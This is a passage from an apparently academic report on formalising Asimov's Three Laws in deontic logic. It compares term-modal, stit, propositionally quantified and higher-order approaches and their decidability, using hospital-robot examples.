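∀x(Robot(x) → (x = R1 ∨ x = R2 ∨ x = R3))

A logic without quantifiers cannot express that the list of humans is complete, so the engineers have to ensure this themselves. That is easy on a closed ward and much harder in a corridor. R1 has no duty towards an unregistered visitor, even if it can see them, because they are not on the list. Under the general law, the duty follows once we add the premise that the visitor is human. One could program R1 to add new people to the list as it meets them, but that instruction would restate the First Law in the program instead of the logic.

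Some laws also have to exist before the robots do. Asimov wrote his in 1942, and a legislature or manufacturer may want to settle the rules before anyone builds the machines. One of Clarke's proposed extra laws forbids robots to help build a robot that is not subject to the laws. No list could name the robots it forbids building, since they would exist only if someone broke that law.

### Where to put the quantifier

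A natural compromise is to keep standard deontic logic (SDL), with its single O, and add predicates and quantifiers. Stef Frijters, Joke Meheus and Frederik Van De Putte argue that this fails to capture general obligations, such as the traffic rule that every driver must give way to a driver coming from the right. On their view, the logic has to represent who bears an obligation, and to whom they owe it, by terms that a quantifier can bind. The reason is easier to see with three versions of a rule about H1:

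| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| O∀x(Robot(x) → ¬Injures(x, H1)) | It ought to be that no robot injures H1 |
| ∀x(Robot(x) → O¬Injures(x, H1)) | For every robot, it ought to be that this robot does not injure H1 |
| ∀x(Robot(x) → ⊙x ¬Injures(x, H1)) | Every robot has an obligation not to injure H1 |

The top formula does not assign the duty to anyone in particular. The duty might belong to the hospital, which could meet it by fitting every robot with an emergency stop. Moving the quantifier to the front, as in the middle formula, does not assign the duty either. The formula ∀y(Patient(y) → O Treated(y)), "every patient ought to be treated", has the same form, but the duty to treat does not fall on the patients. A variable inside the content of an obligation therefore does not identify who has the obligation. Of the three formulas, only the bottom one identifies who has the duty.

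A single O also merges everyone's duties into one. Suppose one doctor orders R1 to get the last free bed for H1, and another orders R2 to get it for H2. If both orders create duties, SDL implies that it ought to be that both patients have the same bed. Each order is consistent on its own, and the contradiction arises only because the two duties share an operator.

### Term-modal logic

Term-modal logic allows a variable as the subscript of an operator. Melvin Fitting, Lars Thalmann and Andrei Voronkov introduced it in 2001 for reasoning about knowledge and belief, so that one could write "everyone knows". Frijters develops several versions for obligation in the 2023 volume of the same conference series, edited by Maranhão, Peterson and colleagues (2023).

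SDL has one set of acceptable worlds. Here each agent has its own set, which contains the worlds where that agent has met all its obligations. ⊙x φ is true when φ holds in every world acceptable for x. (The sign is the same as Horty's, but here no ranking of choices determines the obligations.) Suppose that the only obligation of R1 and R2 is not to injure H1:

| World | R1 injures H1 | R2 injures H1 | Acceptable for R1 | Acceptable for R2 |
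|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | no | no | yes | yes |
| w2 | no | yes | yes | no |
| w3 | yes | no | no | yes |
| w4 | yes | yes | no | no |

The worlds acceptable for R1 are w1 and w2. R1 does not injure H1 in either, so ⊙R1 ¬Injures(R1, H1) is true. R2 injures H1 in w2, so ⊙R1 ¬Injures(R2, H1) is false, and R1 is therefore not answerable for what R2 does. To check "every robot has an obligation not to injure H1", we let x stand for each robot in turn. If w3 comes about, R1 has broken its duty but R2 has not.

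The part of the First Law that concerns agents is now easy to write:

∀x∀y((Robot(x) ∧ Human(y)) → ⊙x ¬Injures(x, y))

The predicate "Injures" replaces the variable p in the original formula. A second formula, with "allows to come to harm" instead of "Injures", would cover inaction.

Frijters's weakest version of term-modal deontic logic permits an agent to have contradictory duties, but an optional axiom rules them out. Even with that axiom, the two orders about the bed are consistent, because the worlds acceptable for R1 need not overlap with those acceptable for R2. Horty's theory would exclude both orders together, since neither robot can guarantee that its patient gets the bed. Term-modal deontic logic has no such built-in connection between what an agent ought to do and what it is able to do.

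Frijters also assumes that the same agents exist in every world, which is awkward for a law about robots nobody has built yet. Padmanabha and Ramanujam (2019), in *Two variable fragment of Term Modal Logic*, instead let new agents appear from one world to the next. They have in mind computer networks that clients join and leave. If people can appear in this way, the position of "every human" makes a difference. The formula above covers the humans who exist now. To cover those who arrive later, the quantifier has to go inside the obligation:

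∀x(Robot(x) → ⊙x ∀y(Human(y) → ¬Injures(x, y)))

This version is closer to what Asimov's sentence seems to mean, because nobody reads it as leaving out people born after 1942.

### Doing without the subscript

Quantifying over agents does not have to involve a special operator. In the 17th century Leibniz analysed the obligatory as what is necessary for a good person to do. Frijters turns this into a definition. Let Q(x) mean that x has met all its obligations, and read □ as "necessarily":

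⊙x φ means □(Q(x) → φ)

"R1 has an obligation not to injure H1" can be read as saying that, necessarily, if R1 has met all its obligations, R1 does not injure H1. The agent is now an argument of an ordinary predicate, "has met all its obligations", so a first-order quantifier can bind a variable in that position. Frijters proves that each of the term-modal deontic logics in the paper is a fragment of an ordinary first-order modal logic with this predicate. The First Law therefore needs quantifiers over agents, but a logician can formalise it without putting variable subscripts on the obligation operator.

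The same method does not seem to work for "sees to it that". In *An Andersonian-Kangerian Reduction of Term-Modal S5*, Frijters explains that the difficulty arises with operators that imply truth, such as "x knows that". The stit operator is one of these, since whatever an agent sees to is the case. For knowledge, Frijters gives a temporary name to all the evidence x has, then asks what holds in every world where x has exactly that evidence. One could try the same with action by naming the choice x is making, but this would also need a principle that agents choose independently, which has no counterpart for knowledge.

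### Obligations owed to someone

Term-modal deontic logic can also represent the person to whom an agent owes a duty. Write ⊙x:y φ for "x has an obligation towards y that φ". One of Frijters's examples is that every parent of a sick child has an obligation towards the child to care for it. The First Law could take this form too:

∀x∀y((Robot(x) ∧ Human(y)) → ⊙x:y ¬Injures(x, y))

If R1 injures H1, it has now wronged H1 in particular. This would be useful to a hospital, which has to know whom to compensate and whose consent matters before an operation.

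Duties owed to different people can conflict. Suppose that R1 owes it to H1 to leave the light on and owes it to H2 to turn the light off. Whether this is a contradiction depends on an optional axiom, by which anything x owes to somebody is also something x ought to do:

⊙x:y φ → ⊙x φ

With this axiom, R1 ought to leave the light on and ought to turn it off, which is inconsistent if an agent's duties cannot contradict each other. Without it, R1's duties to H1 and its duties to H2 are each consistent, although R1 can't meet both. The same approach would help with Ann and Ben, whom a robot cannot both save. The robot owes each of them a rescue, and the theory stays consistent. But the theory doesn't determine what the robot ought to do overall, so somebody still has to add a rule for choosing.

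"The Manchester Twins", by Frijters and Thijs De Coninck, discusses such conflicts in the volume that Liu and colleagues edited. The title recalls a case from 2000, when surgeons in Manchester separated conjoined twins to save one, knowing that the operation would kill the other. It is hard to believe that the surgeons owed nothing to the twin who died, or that the case was a logical contradiction. That seems a good reason to reject the axiom as a strict law. Frijters mentions a version with exceptions.

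The choice between a general law and a list also arises in legal theory. A right such as the right not to be assaulted holds against everyone. The legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld held that every right is a relation between exactly two people, so he had to treat this one as a huge number of separate rights, one against each other person. Sreenivasan (2024), in *Rights in Rem and the Multital Ménagerie*, calls this one of the oddest parts of Hohfeld's account and notes that "everyone" refers to a changing collection of people. In term-modal logic the two views are compatible. The right of a person a to vote becomes ∀x(x ≠ a → ⊙x:a ¬Prevents(x, a)), where the final predicate means that x prevents a from voting. Each instance concerns two people, as Hohfeld wanted, and the quantified formula need not change when people are born or die.

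### The cost of variables for agents

Term-modal logic contains first-order logic, so it is undecidable. According to *Propositional modal logic with implicit modal quantification* (Padmanabha and Ramanujam, 2018), it remains undecidable even without ordinary predicates, when its basic sentences are plain letters and variables appear only as subscripts. Roughly, this is because chains of operators can imitate relations. For example, "x supervises y" can become "p is true in some world acceptable for y from some world acceptable for x".

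Occhipinti Liberman and colleagues prove that the logic becomes decidable again if the numbers of agents and objects are finite and fixed in advance. This is because "every robot" is then shorthand for a list. Padmanabha and Ramanujam proved in 2019 that the logic is still decidable with any number of agents if its formulas use no more than two variables. Three variables are enough to make it undecidable.

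The agent part of the First Law uses only x and y, so it is tempting to conclude that the law is decidable. Whether this follows depends on the rest of the logic:

- **Consistent duties.** The result is for a logic in which an agent's duties may contradict each other. This is easy to put right. A formula with two variables can state that every agent has an acceptable world, and one can repeat it for each layer of "ought" in the question.
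- **Names.** The logic has no names and no identity sign. For a question about one robot and one patient, x and y can serve as the names. A question about R1, R2 and H1 would need another variable or some substitute for names.
- **Ability.** The repaired First Law applies only to injuries that the robot is able to prevent, and "able" needs an operator with no agent attached, ◇. The logic has no such operator. Padmanabha and Ramanujam point out that a third variable could imitate its dual, □, and that their proof depends on this being impossible with two.
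- **Agency.** The logic has one operator for each agent. Horty's has two, "ought" and "sees to it", along with the assumption that agents choose independently.

The result therefore covers the First Law as a bare prohibition, with "Injures" as an unanalysed predicate, but not the law in Horty's logic. Even where the result applies, deciding a question can be slow because the first step of the procedure may lengthen a formula exponentially.

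The version with "every human" inside the obligation is decidable for another reason. Only the variable x reaches into the "ought" from outside, and Padmanabha and Ramanujam note that formulas of this kind are decidable if every quantifier also comes with a suitable restriction. The restriction on y has to mention both x and y. Rewriting "x injures no human" as "nobody whom x injures is human" achieves this:

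∀x(Robot(x) → ⊙x ∀y(Injures(x, y) → ¬Human(y)))

At least two fairly natural ways of stating the prohibition for every robot, however many there are, keep the logic decidable. The difficulties come from the theory of action needed for the clause about inaction.

### Each robot and the robots together

A duty of every robot is different from a duty of the robots as a group. Suppose that both R1 and R2 can switch off H1's life support:

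| | R2 leaves it on | R2 switches it off |
|---|---|---|
| R1 leaves it on | H1 is safe | life support ends |
| R1 switches it off | life support ends | life support ends |

Each row has a cell in which H1 is not safe, so R1 cannot guarantee H1's safety. Each column does too, so neither can R2. Because neither robot can guarantee that life support continues, the inaction clause does not oblige either of them to do so. The injury clause still forbids each robot to end life support, and H1 is safe if both obey, so separate duties are enough in this example.

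They are not always enough. Suppose that a heavy cabinet has fallen on a patient, and that it takes two robots to lift it. If only one lifts, the cabinet tips and crushes the patient further. The numbers are again illustrative values:

| | R2 lifts | R2 holds back |
|---|---|---|
| R1 lifts | the patient is free (2) | the cabinet tips (0) |
| R1 holds back | the cabinet tips (0) | the patient stays trapped (1) |

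Neither R1 nor R2 can free the patient alone, so neither has a duty to do so under the inaction clause. Both robots could stand and watch without breaking the First Law. Horty's dominance test does not produce a duty either. Lifting is better for R1 if R2 lifts and worse if R2 does not, so neither choice dominates. But the best of the pair's four combined choices is the one where both lift, so the pair ought to free the patient even though neither robot has a duty to lift.

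"Every robot ought" cannot express a group's obligation, whatever the range of x, so the subscript has to stand for a group. Herzig and Schwarzentruber (2008) write [J] p for "group J sees to it that p". In this logic any set of agents is a group, and its possible actions are all the combinations of its members' actions. In *Expressivity Results for Deontic Logics of Collective Agency*, Tamminga, Duijf and Van De Putte add obligations for groups and individuals, and compare 27 parts of the resulting language to find out when collective notions reduce to others.

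The definition of a group is very broad. If R1 in London crushes a patient's hand while R2 in Tokyo delivers some medicine, the pair "sees to" both results, even though the robots have never been in contact. *Fixing Group STIT* (Khaitovich 2023) lists shared agency and group formation among the definition's philosophical problems. For a law about responsibility, one would want at least some communication between the robots before holding R2 accountable for the crushed hand.

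Group agency is also hard to reason about. Herzig and Schwarzentruber showed that group stit logic is undecidable with three or more agents, and that no finite set of axioms captures it. Khaitovich outlines the reason. With three agents, one can picture the combinations of choices as points in a three-dimensional grid. An operator for "everyone but R1" holds the other agents' choices fixed and varies only R1's, so formulas can describe steps along each axis. Such formulas can encode the tiling problem, which asks whether copies of a given set of coloured tiles can cover an infinite floor with matching edges. No algorithm solves this problem for every set of tiles, so no algorithm can decide every formula of the logic.

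This logic has no quantifiers and no "ought", and its agents come from a fixed list. An engineer who rejects variables to keep reasoning decidable would therefore still lose decidability by adding operators for every group. The undecidability result does not apply to two robots alone, but a nurse whose choices also matter makes three agents, and then it does. Fifty robots also form more than a quadrillion groups, so nobody could write out a separate rule for each one. A program can still check every combination of choices in one particular ward if the choices are finite, because undecidability concerns what holds in all possible situations.

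### Whether a finite list could be long enough

For questions about what follows from the law, a bound on the number of agents would settle the dispute between the list and the quantifier. Padmanabha and Ramanujam prove their result on two variables by finding such a bound. If a formula can be true at all, it can be true with at most a certain number of agents, which can be calculated from the formula. Designers who want to know whether a code ever gives a robot contradictory duties, in a hospital of any size, could calculate the bound and check only the sizes up to it. For such questions, a long enough list gives the same answers as the quantifier, though the quantifier saves a lot of writing.

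Full term-modal logic cannot have such a bound. It is decidable for any fixed finite number of agents, so a calculable bound would make the whole logic decidable, which it is not. Even checking lists of every finite length can give the wrong answer. Suppose that every robot has a supervisor, that no robot supervises itself, and that a supervisor's supervisor also counts as a supervisor. In any finite group of robots, the chain of supervisors eventually returns to a robot already in it, which must then supervise itself. The rules are therefore contradictory for every finite number of robots but consistent for an infinite number. The rule about a supervisor's supervisor needs three variables.

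Nobody seems to have established whether there is a bound on how many agents must be checked in a logic that combines variables for agents with Horty's "ought", the "sees to it" operator and ability. If there is, an engineer could test the repaired First Law on finite lists of agents and trust the answers for hospitals of any size. Otherwise, some questions about all robots will have no finite check.

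A bound would not help a robot that meets somebody missing from its list, so the hospital has to keep the list complete whenever a robot acts. It can probably do this in an intensive care unit with locked doors and a register of visitors, but it can't at the hospital entrance.

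## Whether the laws must quantify over states of affairs

A hospital with locked doors can list its robots, staff and visitors, but a complete list of everything that could injure them is much harder to write. Bringsjord and colleagues don't need one because the variable p in their First Law formula covers anything injurious to a human.

The First Law has to treat injuries one at a time, so it must quantify over something that distinguishes them. Dropping p would give the simpler formula ⊙x ¬Harmed(y), "x ought to see to it that y is not harmed", which does not distinguish injuries. Suppose that H1 already has a broken arm. "H1 is harmed" is then settled, so R1 cannot prevent it. Since the repaired First Law covers only what a robot can prevent, R1 would have no duty to stop H1 from also falling out of bed.

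However, the variable p has two roles. In ⊙x ¬p it takes the place of a sentence, since "not" and "ought to see to it that" apply to sentences. In Injurious(p, y) it takes the place of a name, since a first-order predicate applies to names. First-order grammar does not let one variable do both. Fritz illustrates the problem in *Propositional Quantifiers* (2023) with the sentence "Everything Kushim believes is true". If "believes" is a predicate, the obvious translation is ∀x(Believes(kushim, x) → x), which is ungrammatical because x takes the place of a name, but the arrow must be followed by a sentence.

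Logicians can make p a sentence in both places by treating "injurious" as an operator, like "believes that" in the deontic cognitive event calculus. They can also make p a name in both places by treating "ought" as a predicate. The most modest solution is to leave the variable out of the language.

### One axiom for each sentence

The First Law can be a schema, like the axioms of standard deontic logic (SDL). For each sentence φ of the language, the designers accept:

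∀x∀y((Robot(x) ∧ Human(y)) → (Injurious(φ, y) → ⊙x ¬φ))

Nobody has to list the harms in advance. When a robot learns that a new state of affairs is injurious, it substitutes the sentence describing it for φ. The law has infinitely many instances, but any one proof uses only finitely many. These instances can replace the quantified law because "for every p" stands at the front of it, and asserting something for every p is much the same as asserting each instance. The instances leave out only states of affairs that no sentence of the language describes, and a robot could not have learned that those were injurious.

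Overseers can test whether another code implies the First Law by picking a letter that does not occur in that code and trying to prove the law's instance for that letter. If they succeed, the same proof works for every sentence, because the code contains no assumptions about the letter that the proof could have used.

So footnote 11 overstates what the First Law needs, at least as far as p is concerned. The Second Law is harder.

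### The exception in the Second Law

One way to spell out the Second Law's exception is that a robot must obey an order if no injurious state of affairs would follow from obeying. The following formalisation, and the arguments about it, are this report's own:

∀x∀y∀p((Robot(x) ∧ Human(y) ∧ Orders(y, x, p) ∧ ¬∃q Harm(x, p, q)) → ⊙x p)

Orders(y, x, p) means that y orders x to see to it that p. Harm(x, p, q) abbreviates three conditions:

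- Some human z is such that q is injurious to z.
- □([x] p → q): it is settled that if x sees to it that p, then q.
- ◇¬q: it is still possible that q will not happen.

Without the last condition, a robot on a ward with a wounded patient would have no duty to obey any order. The wound is there whatever the robot does, so it would count as "following" from every order.

The quantifier ∀p is at the front again and can become a schema. But ∃q is inside the condition. Suppose that we try to replace it in the same way, by accepting this for every sentence φ:

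(Robot(x) ∧ Human(y) ∧ Orders(y, x, p) ∧ ¬Harm(x, p, φ)) → ⊙x p

Now a visitor orders R1 to switch off H1's ventilator. If φ is "H1 stops breathing", the condition fails, and this instance gives R1 no duty. But if φ is "the corridor light is on", the condition holds, because the light being on is not an injury that would result from obeying. This instance therefore obliges R1 to switch off the ventilator. Because all instances of the schema hold, one irrelevant sentence is enough to remove the exception.

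With its quantifiers moved to the front, the Second Law reads "for every order p there is some q such that either q is a harm that would result from obeying p or the robot ought to obey p". A schema cannot express this, because it can express "every" but not a "some" that depends on it.

A schema can express the half of the exception that says when the robot need not obey. "If some harm would result, the robot has no duty to obey" is equivalent to "for every q, if q is a harm that would result, the robot has no duty to obey", which can be a schema. The injury clause of the First Law already implies this, since a duty to obey would bring with it a duty to cause the harm. However, schemas cannot state the robot's duty to obey harmless orders.

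The inner quantifier disappears if the designers list the harms. With three of them, ¬∃q Harm(x, p, q) becomes:

¬Harm(x, p, q₁) ∧ ¬Harm(x, p, q₂) ∧ ¬Harm(x, p, q₃)

An incomplete list is more dangerous here than in the First Law. If the designers forget a harm in the First Law, the robot lacks a duty to prevent it. If they also forget it in the Second, the robot has a duty to cause it whenever someone gives the order. (Ranking the First Law above the Second, as defeasible logic does, avoids writing the exception at all, but the robot then obeys whenever it has no information about harm.)

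A law that quantifies over states of affairs still needs a list of harms in practice. To derive a duty to obey, a robot has to prove that no harm would result, and particular facts alone cannot prove this. The robot also needs a general premise, such as "the only injuries that can occur on this ward are these". The quantifier lets designers write that premise down so that overseers can question it, and the law need not change when the list does.

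### States of affairs as sets of worlds

Propositional quantifiers allow "some q" inside a formula. *Sahlqvist Correspondence Theory for Second-Order Propositional Modal Logic* (Zhao 2021) sets out the usual account, in which a state of affairs is the set of possible worlds where it holds. "For every p" then means "whichever set of worlds p stands for".

In ordinary propositional logic, quantifiers over states of affairs add no expressive power. Only the truth value of p matters there, so, as Fritz shows, "for every p" just means that the formula is true both when p is a tautology and when p is a contradiction. "Ought" depends on more than truth values, so the First Law's quantifier can't be eliminated in the same way. Doing so would reduce the law to a claim about whether tautologies and contradictions injure people.

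If a ward has four conditions that can each be true or false, there are 16 possible worlds, and p ranges over 65,536 sets of them. With five conditions, there are 32 worlds and more than four billion sets. Most of these sets correspond to states of affairs that nobody would think of, such as "either H1 is asleep and the light is on, or H2 is awake and the door is shut".

Some of these artificial states of affairs cause trouble even for the repaired First Law. Let w be "H1 has a wound", which is settled, and let l be "the light is on", which R1 controls. It is tempting to say that any state of affairs that includes an injury is itself injurious. But then:

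1. "H1 has a wound and the light is on" is injurious to H1. R1 can prevent it by switching the light off, so it ought to: ⊙R1 ¬(w ∧ l).
2. "H1 has a wound and the light is off" is also injurious. R1 can prevent it by switching the light on: ⊙R1 ¬(w ∧ ¬l).
3. The wound is settled, so preventing the first combination requires the light to be off and preventing the second requires it to be on. R1 therefore has contradictory duties.

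The Second Law has a similar problem. If someone orders R1 to fetch a bandage, "H1 has a wound and R1 fetches a bandage" is not yet settled and would follow from R1's obeying. If this state of affairs counts as an injury, R1 has no duty to fetch the bandage.

The remedy is to deny that adding an irrelevant condition to an injury makes a new injury. This is reasonable, but the designers then have to specify which of the four billion sets count as injuries, or find a rule for deciding. A schema has the same problem, since the language contains sentences for these combinations. The problem would not arise if the variable ranged only over basic conditions like "H1 has a wound".

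### How hard the reasoning becomes

Quantifying over sets of worlds makes reasoning much harder. Kit Fine showed in 1970 that adding propositional quantifiers makes several standard modal logics undecidable, as Bednarczyk and Demri (2021) recount in *Why Does Propositional Quantification Make Modal and Temporal Logics on Trees Robustly Hard?* The logics differ in which worlds are accessible from which:

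| Logic | Condition on accessibility | With propositional quantifiers |
|---|---|---|
| K | None | Undecidable |
| T | Every world is accessible from itself | Undecidable |
| K4 | What is accessible in two steps is accessible in one | Undecidable |
| S4 | Both of the conditions for T and K4 | Undecidable |
| S5 | Worlds form groups, and all worlds in a group are accessible from each other | Decidable |

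The undecidable logics are harder than first-order logic. According to Antonelli and Thomason, in *Representability in second-order propositional poly-modal logic*, K, T, K4 and S4 all become as difficult as second-order logic, which quantifies over sets and relations as well as things. Every valid formula of first-order logic has a proof, but by Gödel's incompleteness theorems, no proof system captures all the valid formulas of second-order logic, so a proof search in any system will miss some of them.

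SDL with propositional quantifiers is as hard as second-order logic. This follows from a proof that Michael Kaminski and Michael Tiomkin published in 1996. According to Fritz (2022), in *Axiomatizability of propositionally quantified modal logics*, the proof covers every modal logic weaker than S4.2. SDL is one of these, because its axioms all hold in S4.2.

Horty's logic needs a separate check because its operators obey stronger principles than O does. Both "it is settled that" and "x sees to it that" are S5 operators, and S5 is the decidable case. But Kaminski and Tiomkin, and later Antonelli and Thomason, showed that having two S5 operators makes the logic undecidable again. Their result is for unrelated operators, so it does not directly apply to the two in a single robot's logic, □ and [R1], which are related. A robot's choices subdivide what is possible, so whatever is settled is also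 something the robot sees to: □p → [R1] p. Fritz reports that when one S5 operator is nested in another like this, the logic with propositional quantifiers is decidable.

Adding the robot's "ought" probably changes nothing, since in Horty's theory it only marks some of the robot's choices as best. By itself, the operator ⊙ for one agent obeys the principles of the logic KD45, and Fritz cites Ding's proof that KD45 remains decidable when propositional quantifiers are added.

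When two agents choose independently, neither choice is nested in the other. R1's choices form the rows of a grid and R2's the columns, as in the earlier tables. In *Propositional quantification in Bimodal S5*, Fritz proves that two S5 operators with propositional quantifiers are as hard as second-order logic on such grids, and extends the proof to every weaker logic down to the one where the operators are unrelated. Stit logic for two agents falls within this range, because each perfect grid, with one history in every cell, is a possible arrangement of two agents' choices, and every arrangement of their choices gives two S5 operators. So Fritz's theorem seems to imply that stit logic with propositional quantifiers is at least as hard as second-order logic once there are two agents, although Fritz does not discuss stit.

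The reason, roughly, is that a set of cells in a grid pairs rows with columns. Quantifying over sets of cells therefore amounts to quantifying over relations, which gives second-order logic its power. With one agent, the worlds are divided only into rows, so sets of worlds cannot encode arbitrary relations.

| Operators | With propositional quantifiers | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| SDL's O | As hard as second-order logic | Inference from Kaminski and Tiomkin |
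| ⊙ for one agent, alone | Decidable | Inference from Ding |
| □ and [x] for one agent | Decidable | Fritz's result on nested operators |
| [x] and [y] for two agents | At least as hard as second-order logic | Inference from Fritz's result on grids |

A robot that shares a ward with one nurse already falls in the last row. Horty's logic without propositional quantifiers is decidable for any fixed number of agents, so the undecidability comes only from quantifying over p.

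These results are about whole languages, in which quantifiers can be nested to any depth, but the Three Laws need only a few quantifiers. Nobody seems to have worked out how hard it is to reason with a code in which "some q" occurs only inside exceptions like the one in the Second Law.

Restricting the models can also restore decidability. Bednarczyk and Demri study modal and temporal logics whose worlds form a tree, as the possible futures of a single computer program do. These logics are decidable with propositional quantifiers, but the time needed can grow like a tower of exponentials (2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2, and so on) whose height increases with the size of the formula. A basic logic whose only operator is for the next step needs much less time if each world has at most a fixed number of successors. Time in stit theory is also a tree, but the agents' choices form a grid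 at every moment, so these results do not apply directly to several robots.

### States of affairs as objects

The same 2006 paper that calls for a more expressive logic also contains a way to manage with first-order logic. To let readers check the hospital example with a first-order prover, Bringsjord and colleagues turn the deontic operators and the connectives into functions, which build names out of names, and add a predicate T for "is a theorem". The duty in the code O* then becomes:

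O* → T(o(r1, n(term)))

Here *term* is the name of a state of affairs, n(term) names its negation, and o(r1, n(term)) names the state of affairs in which R1 ought to see to that negation. T turns the whole name into a sentence. Nothing prevents an ordinary variable from taking the place of *term*, so the First Law can be written like this:

∀x∀y∀p((Robot(x) ∧ Human(y) ∧ Injurious(p, y)) → T(o(x, n(p))))

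The oddity is gone because p is a name throughout, and the formula is entirely first-order. The Second Law's "some q" is no problem either. Bringsjord and colleagues do not point this out, but they say that encoding richer logics in first-order logic is "key", since automated provers are strongest there.

The encoding uses two negations, ¬ for sentences and n for names, and the designers need axioms to connect them. Fritz regards this duplication as awkward, since there is intuitively only one concept of negation. The two are also not equivalent if T means "is a theorem", because there may be no proof of either *term* or n(term). Without a further axiom, the prover also cannot derive that n(n(term)) is the same state of affairs as *term*, so a fact about injury stated with one name does not carry over to the other.

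The paper's functions also cover only the connectives and operators, not quantifiers, so a name like o(r1, …) cannot contain "every human", which R1's duty needs in order to cover people who do not exist yet. Designers could extend the naming system to every sentence of the language, but that leads to paradox. Alfred Tarski showed that a language cannot, without contradiction, contain a predicate that is true of exactly its own true sentences. Richard Montague proved a similar result for "necessary" in 1963, and Richmond Thomason extended it in 1980 to belief, which, like obligation, can concern things that are not true.

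A version of the argument works for Horty's ought. Suppose that "R1 ought to see to" is a predicate of sentences, and that the language can describe its own sentences well enough to form a sentence G equivalent to "it is not the case that R1 ought to see to G". Then:

1. Suppose that R1 ought to see to G. In Horty's logic, whether an obligation exists is settled, and whatever is settled is obligatory. So R1 also ought to see to it that it has this obligation.
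2. G implies that R1 has no such obligation. By the side-effects principle, R1 ought to see to it that it does not have the obligation.
3. These two duties contradict each other, which Horty's logic rules out. So it is not the case that R1 ought to see to G.
4. That is equivalent to G, so we have proved G.
5. Whatever can be proved counts as obligatory, so R1 ought to see to G. This contradicts step 3.

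The hospital example avoids inconsistency because its names are built up from basic ones like *term*, and none of them can refer to itself. Inconsistency can arise only with a much richer system of names. The names could also stand for what sentences express instead of the sentences themselves. Fritz notes that this generally avoids the inconsistency in the case of truth, but commits the logician to the existence of propositions as objects.

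Another way to stay within mostly first-order logic is to avoid naming the content of obligations at all. Kalala, Kiringa and Yeap (2026), in *Obligation-Producing Actions in Situation Calculus*, do this in a formalism that describes the world by the sequence of actions so far, which it calls a situation. They define "φ is obligatory in situation s" as an abbreviation:

Oblg(φ, s) means ∀s′(O(s′, s) → φ[s′])

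In words, φ holds in every situation s′ that is acceptable from s. Here O is a relation between situations. In their example, someone who unlocks a door becomes obliged to get it locked again, and locking it creates an obligation to notify the manager. An obligation lasts until some action fulfils it. To find out what is obligatory after a series of actions, the system rewrites the question, removing one action at a time, until it is about the starting situation. This procedure suits a robot that needs an answer about one particular plan.

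The quantifier in this definition ranges over situations, but φ is a placeholder for a formula, so the definition is a schema. Kalala and colleagues assume that there are finitely many actions that produce obligations, each tied to a particular condition. Their system could oblige a robot to prevent each injury on a list, but it has no variable for stating in general that no injury would follow.

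The event calculus is a compromise, since a variable can range over its fluents, which are basic conditions such as "H1 has a wound". Fluents contain no "ought" that could refer to itself, and they do not automatically include artificial combinations like "H1 has a wound and the light is on". But sometimes a combination causes the harm, as when two drugs are dangerous only if taken together. The designers then have to add "H1 has taken both drugs" as a separate fluent.

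### Higher-order logic

Higher-order logic lets variables range over things, sets of things, functions on those sets, and so on. *Designing Normative Theories of Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre, 2019) uses it as a common language for many deontic logics. The paper's framework, LogiKEY, relies on existing theorem provers for higher-order logic, so nobody has to build a new prover for each logic of obligation.

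The central idea is to define a modal operator by what it means. A state of affairs becomes a function that takes a world and returns true or false. "Ought" then takes one short formula:

O = λφ. λw. ∀v(R(w, v) → φ(v))

The symbol λ introduces the input to a function. The formula takes a state of affairs φ and a world w, and returns "true" if φ holds at every world v that is acceptable from w. This defines O inside the logic itself, using the possible-worlds account, so the rule for theorems and the axiom A2 become provable. Adding the assumption that every world has at least one acceptable world makes A3 provable too, and the result is SDL. Users can hide the definition and type ordinary deontic formulas.

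In higher-order logic, the First Law formula needs almost no change to be grammatical. States of affairs are functions, and functions can be inputs to other functions, so both "ought" and "injurious" can apply to p. The quantifiers ∀p and ∃q are already available, since the logic has quantifiers for every type. Every expression has a type, and a function accepts only inputs of the right type, so no function can apply to itself, which blocks the paradoxes.

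Benzmüller and colleagues list the logics that they and others have implemented, including SDL, two logics of conditional obligation and parts of a rule-based logic. Horty's logic is not on the list, though they mention it as a starting point for adding agents. It should be possible to define [x] in the same style by quantifying over the worlds that x's choice leaves open, and ⊙x by quantifying over the worlds that x's best choices leave open.

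Easy questions stay easy in an expressive language. A question from a decidable logic translates into a decidable part of higher-order logic, and the provers pass it to specialised programs that handle such problems well. A robot's designers therefore have good reason not to limit themselves to a small logic from the start, since they can state the general law in a large logic and still get automatic answers to the easy questions.

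Higher-order logic also offers a compromise over the incompleteness of second-order logic. Benzmüller and colleagues adopt Leon Henkin's interpretation, in which a variable for sets need not range over all possible sets. A search can then find a proof of every formula that is valid under this interpretation. Anything proved this way is also true when the variables do range over all sets. Some truths that hold only when they range over all sets cannot be proved, but it would be surprising if a hospital's code depended on those.

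Fuenmayor and Benzmüller describe a demanding test of the approach in *Normative Reasoning with Expressive Logic Combinations*. They encoded an argument by the philosopher Alan Gewirth, who held that anyone who acts for a purpose must claim rights to freedom and well-being and must grant the same rights to others. The encoding requires quantifiers over more than individuals, and it combines a logic of conditional obligation with a theory of words like "I" and "now". Theorem provers helped them reconstruct the argument and find some hidden problems in it. They cite the 2006 hospital paper among the earlier work they claim to improve on, on the grounds that their logic avoids Chisholm's paradox, allows higher-order quantifiers and keeps the formulas readable.

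*Formalizing Kantian Ethics* shows how much of an ethical theory can be formalised without quantifying over states of affairs. It formalises Kant's principle that people should act only on maxims that they could will as universal laws. A maxim pairs an action with a purpose, such as making a false promise to get travel money. The logic has quantifiers for agents, actions and objects, but the theory generalises about purposes from outside the language. To universalise a maxim, for example, one replaces the names in its formula with variables. Under one of the theory's rules, for anything an agent wills, there is some formula that must be true for the agent to will it, but the proofs use only one instance, that the agent is alive.

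The paper proves by hand that three maxims are impermissible: the false promise, murdering a rival for a job, and never helping others. Each proof derives a contradiction from the agent's willing both the maxim and the universal law. Proving a maxim permissible is harder because it requires showing that no contradiction follows, and with first-order quantifiers no general method can always confirm that. A robot that needed a proof of permissibility before each action could wait forever. Under the theory, a maxim is impermissible by default unless it can be proved permissible, so the theory would tend to forbid too much in such cases.

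### Undecidability and actual proofs

Designers of a hospital robot have a limited number of questions about one code, and each may have a short proof even in an undecidable logic. Benzmüller and colleagues conclude from their case studies that undecidability "often does not hinder efficient experimentation". Their tools also include programs that search for a small situation in which a formula is false. If a proposed code lets a robot injure someone, such a program may quickly find an example without having to consider situations of every size.

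Much of this work has depended on experts who guide the provers by hand, but AI models can now write proofs that a computer can check. A simple program can verify each step, even in a logic where finding proofs is not mechanical, so readers do not have to trust the AI.

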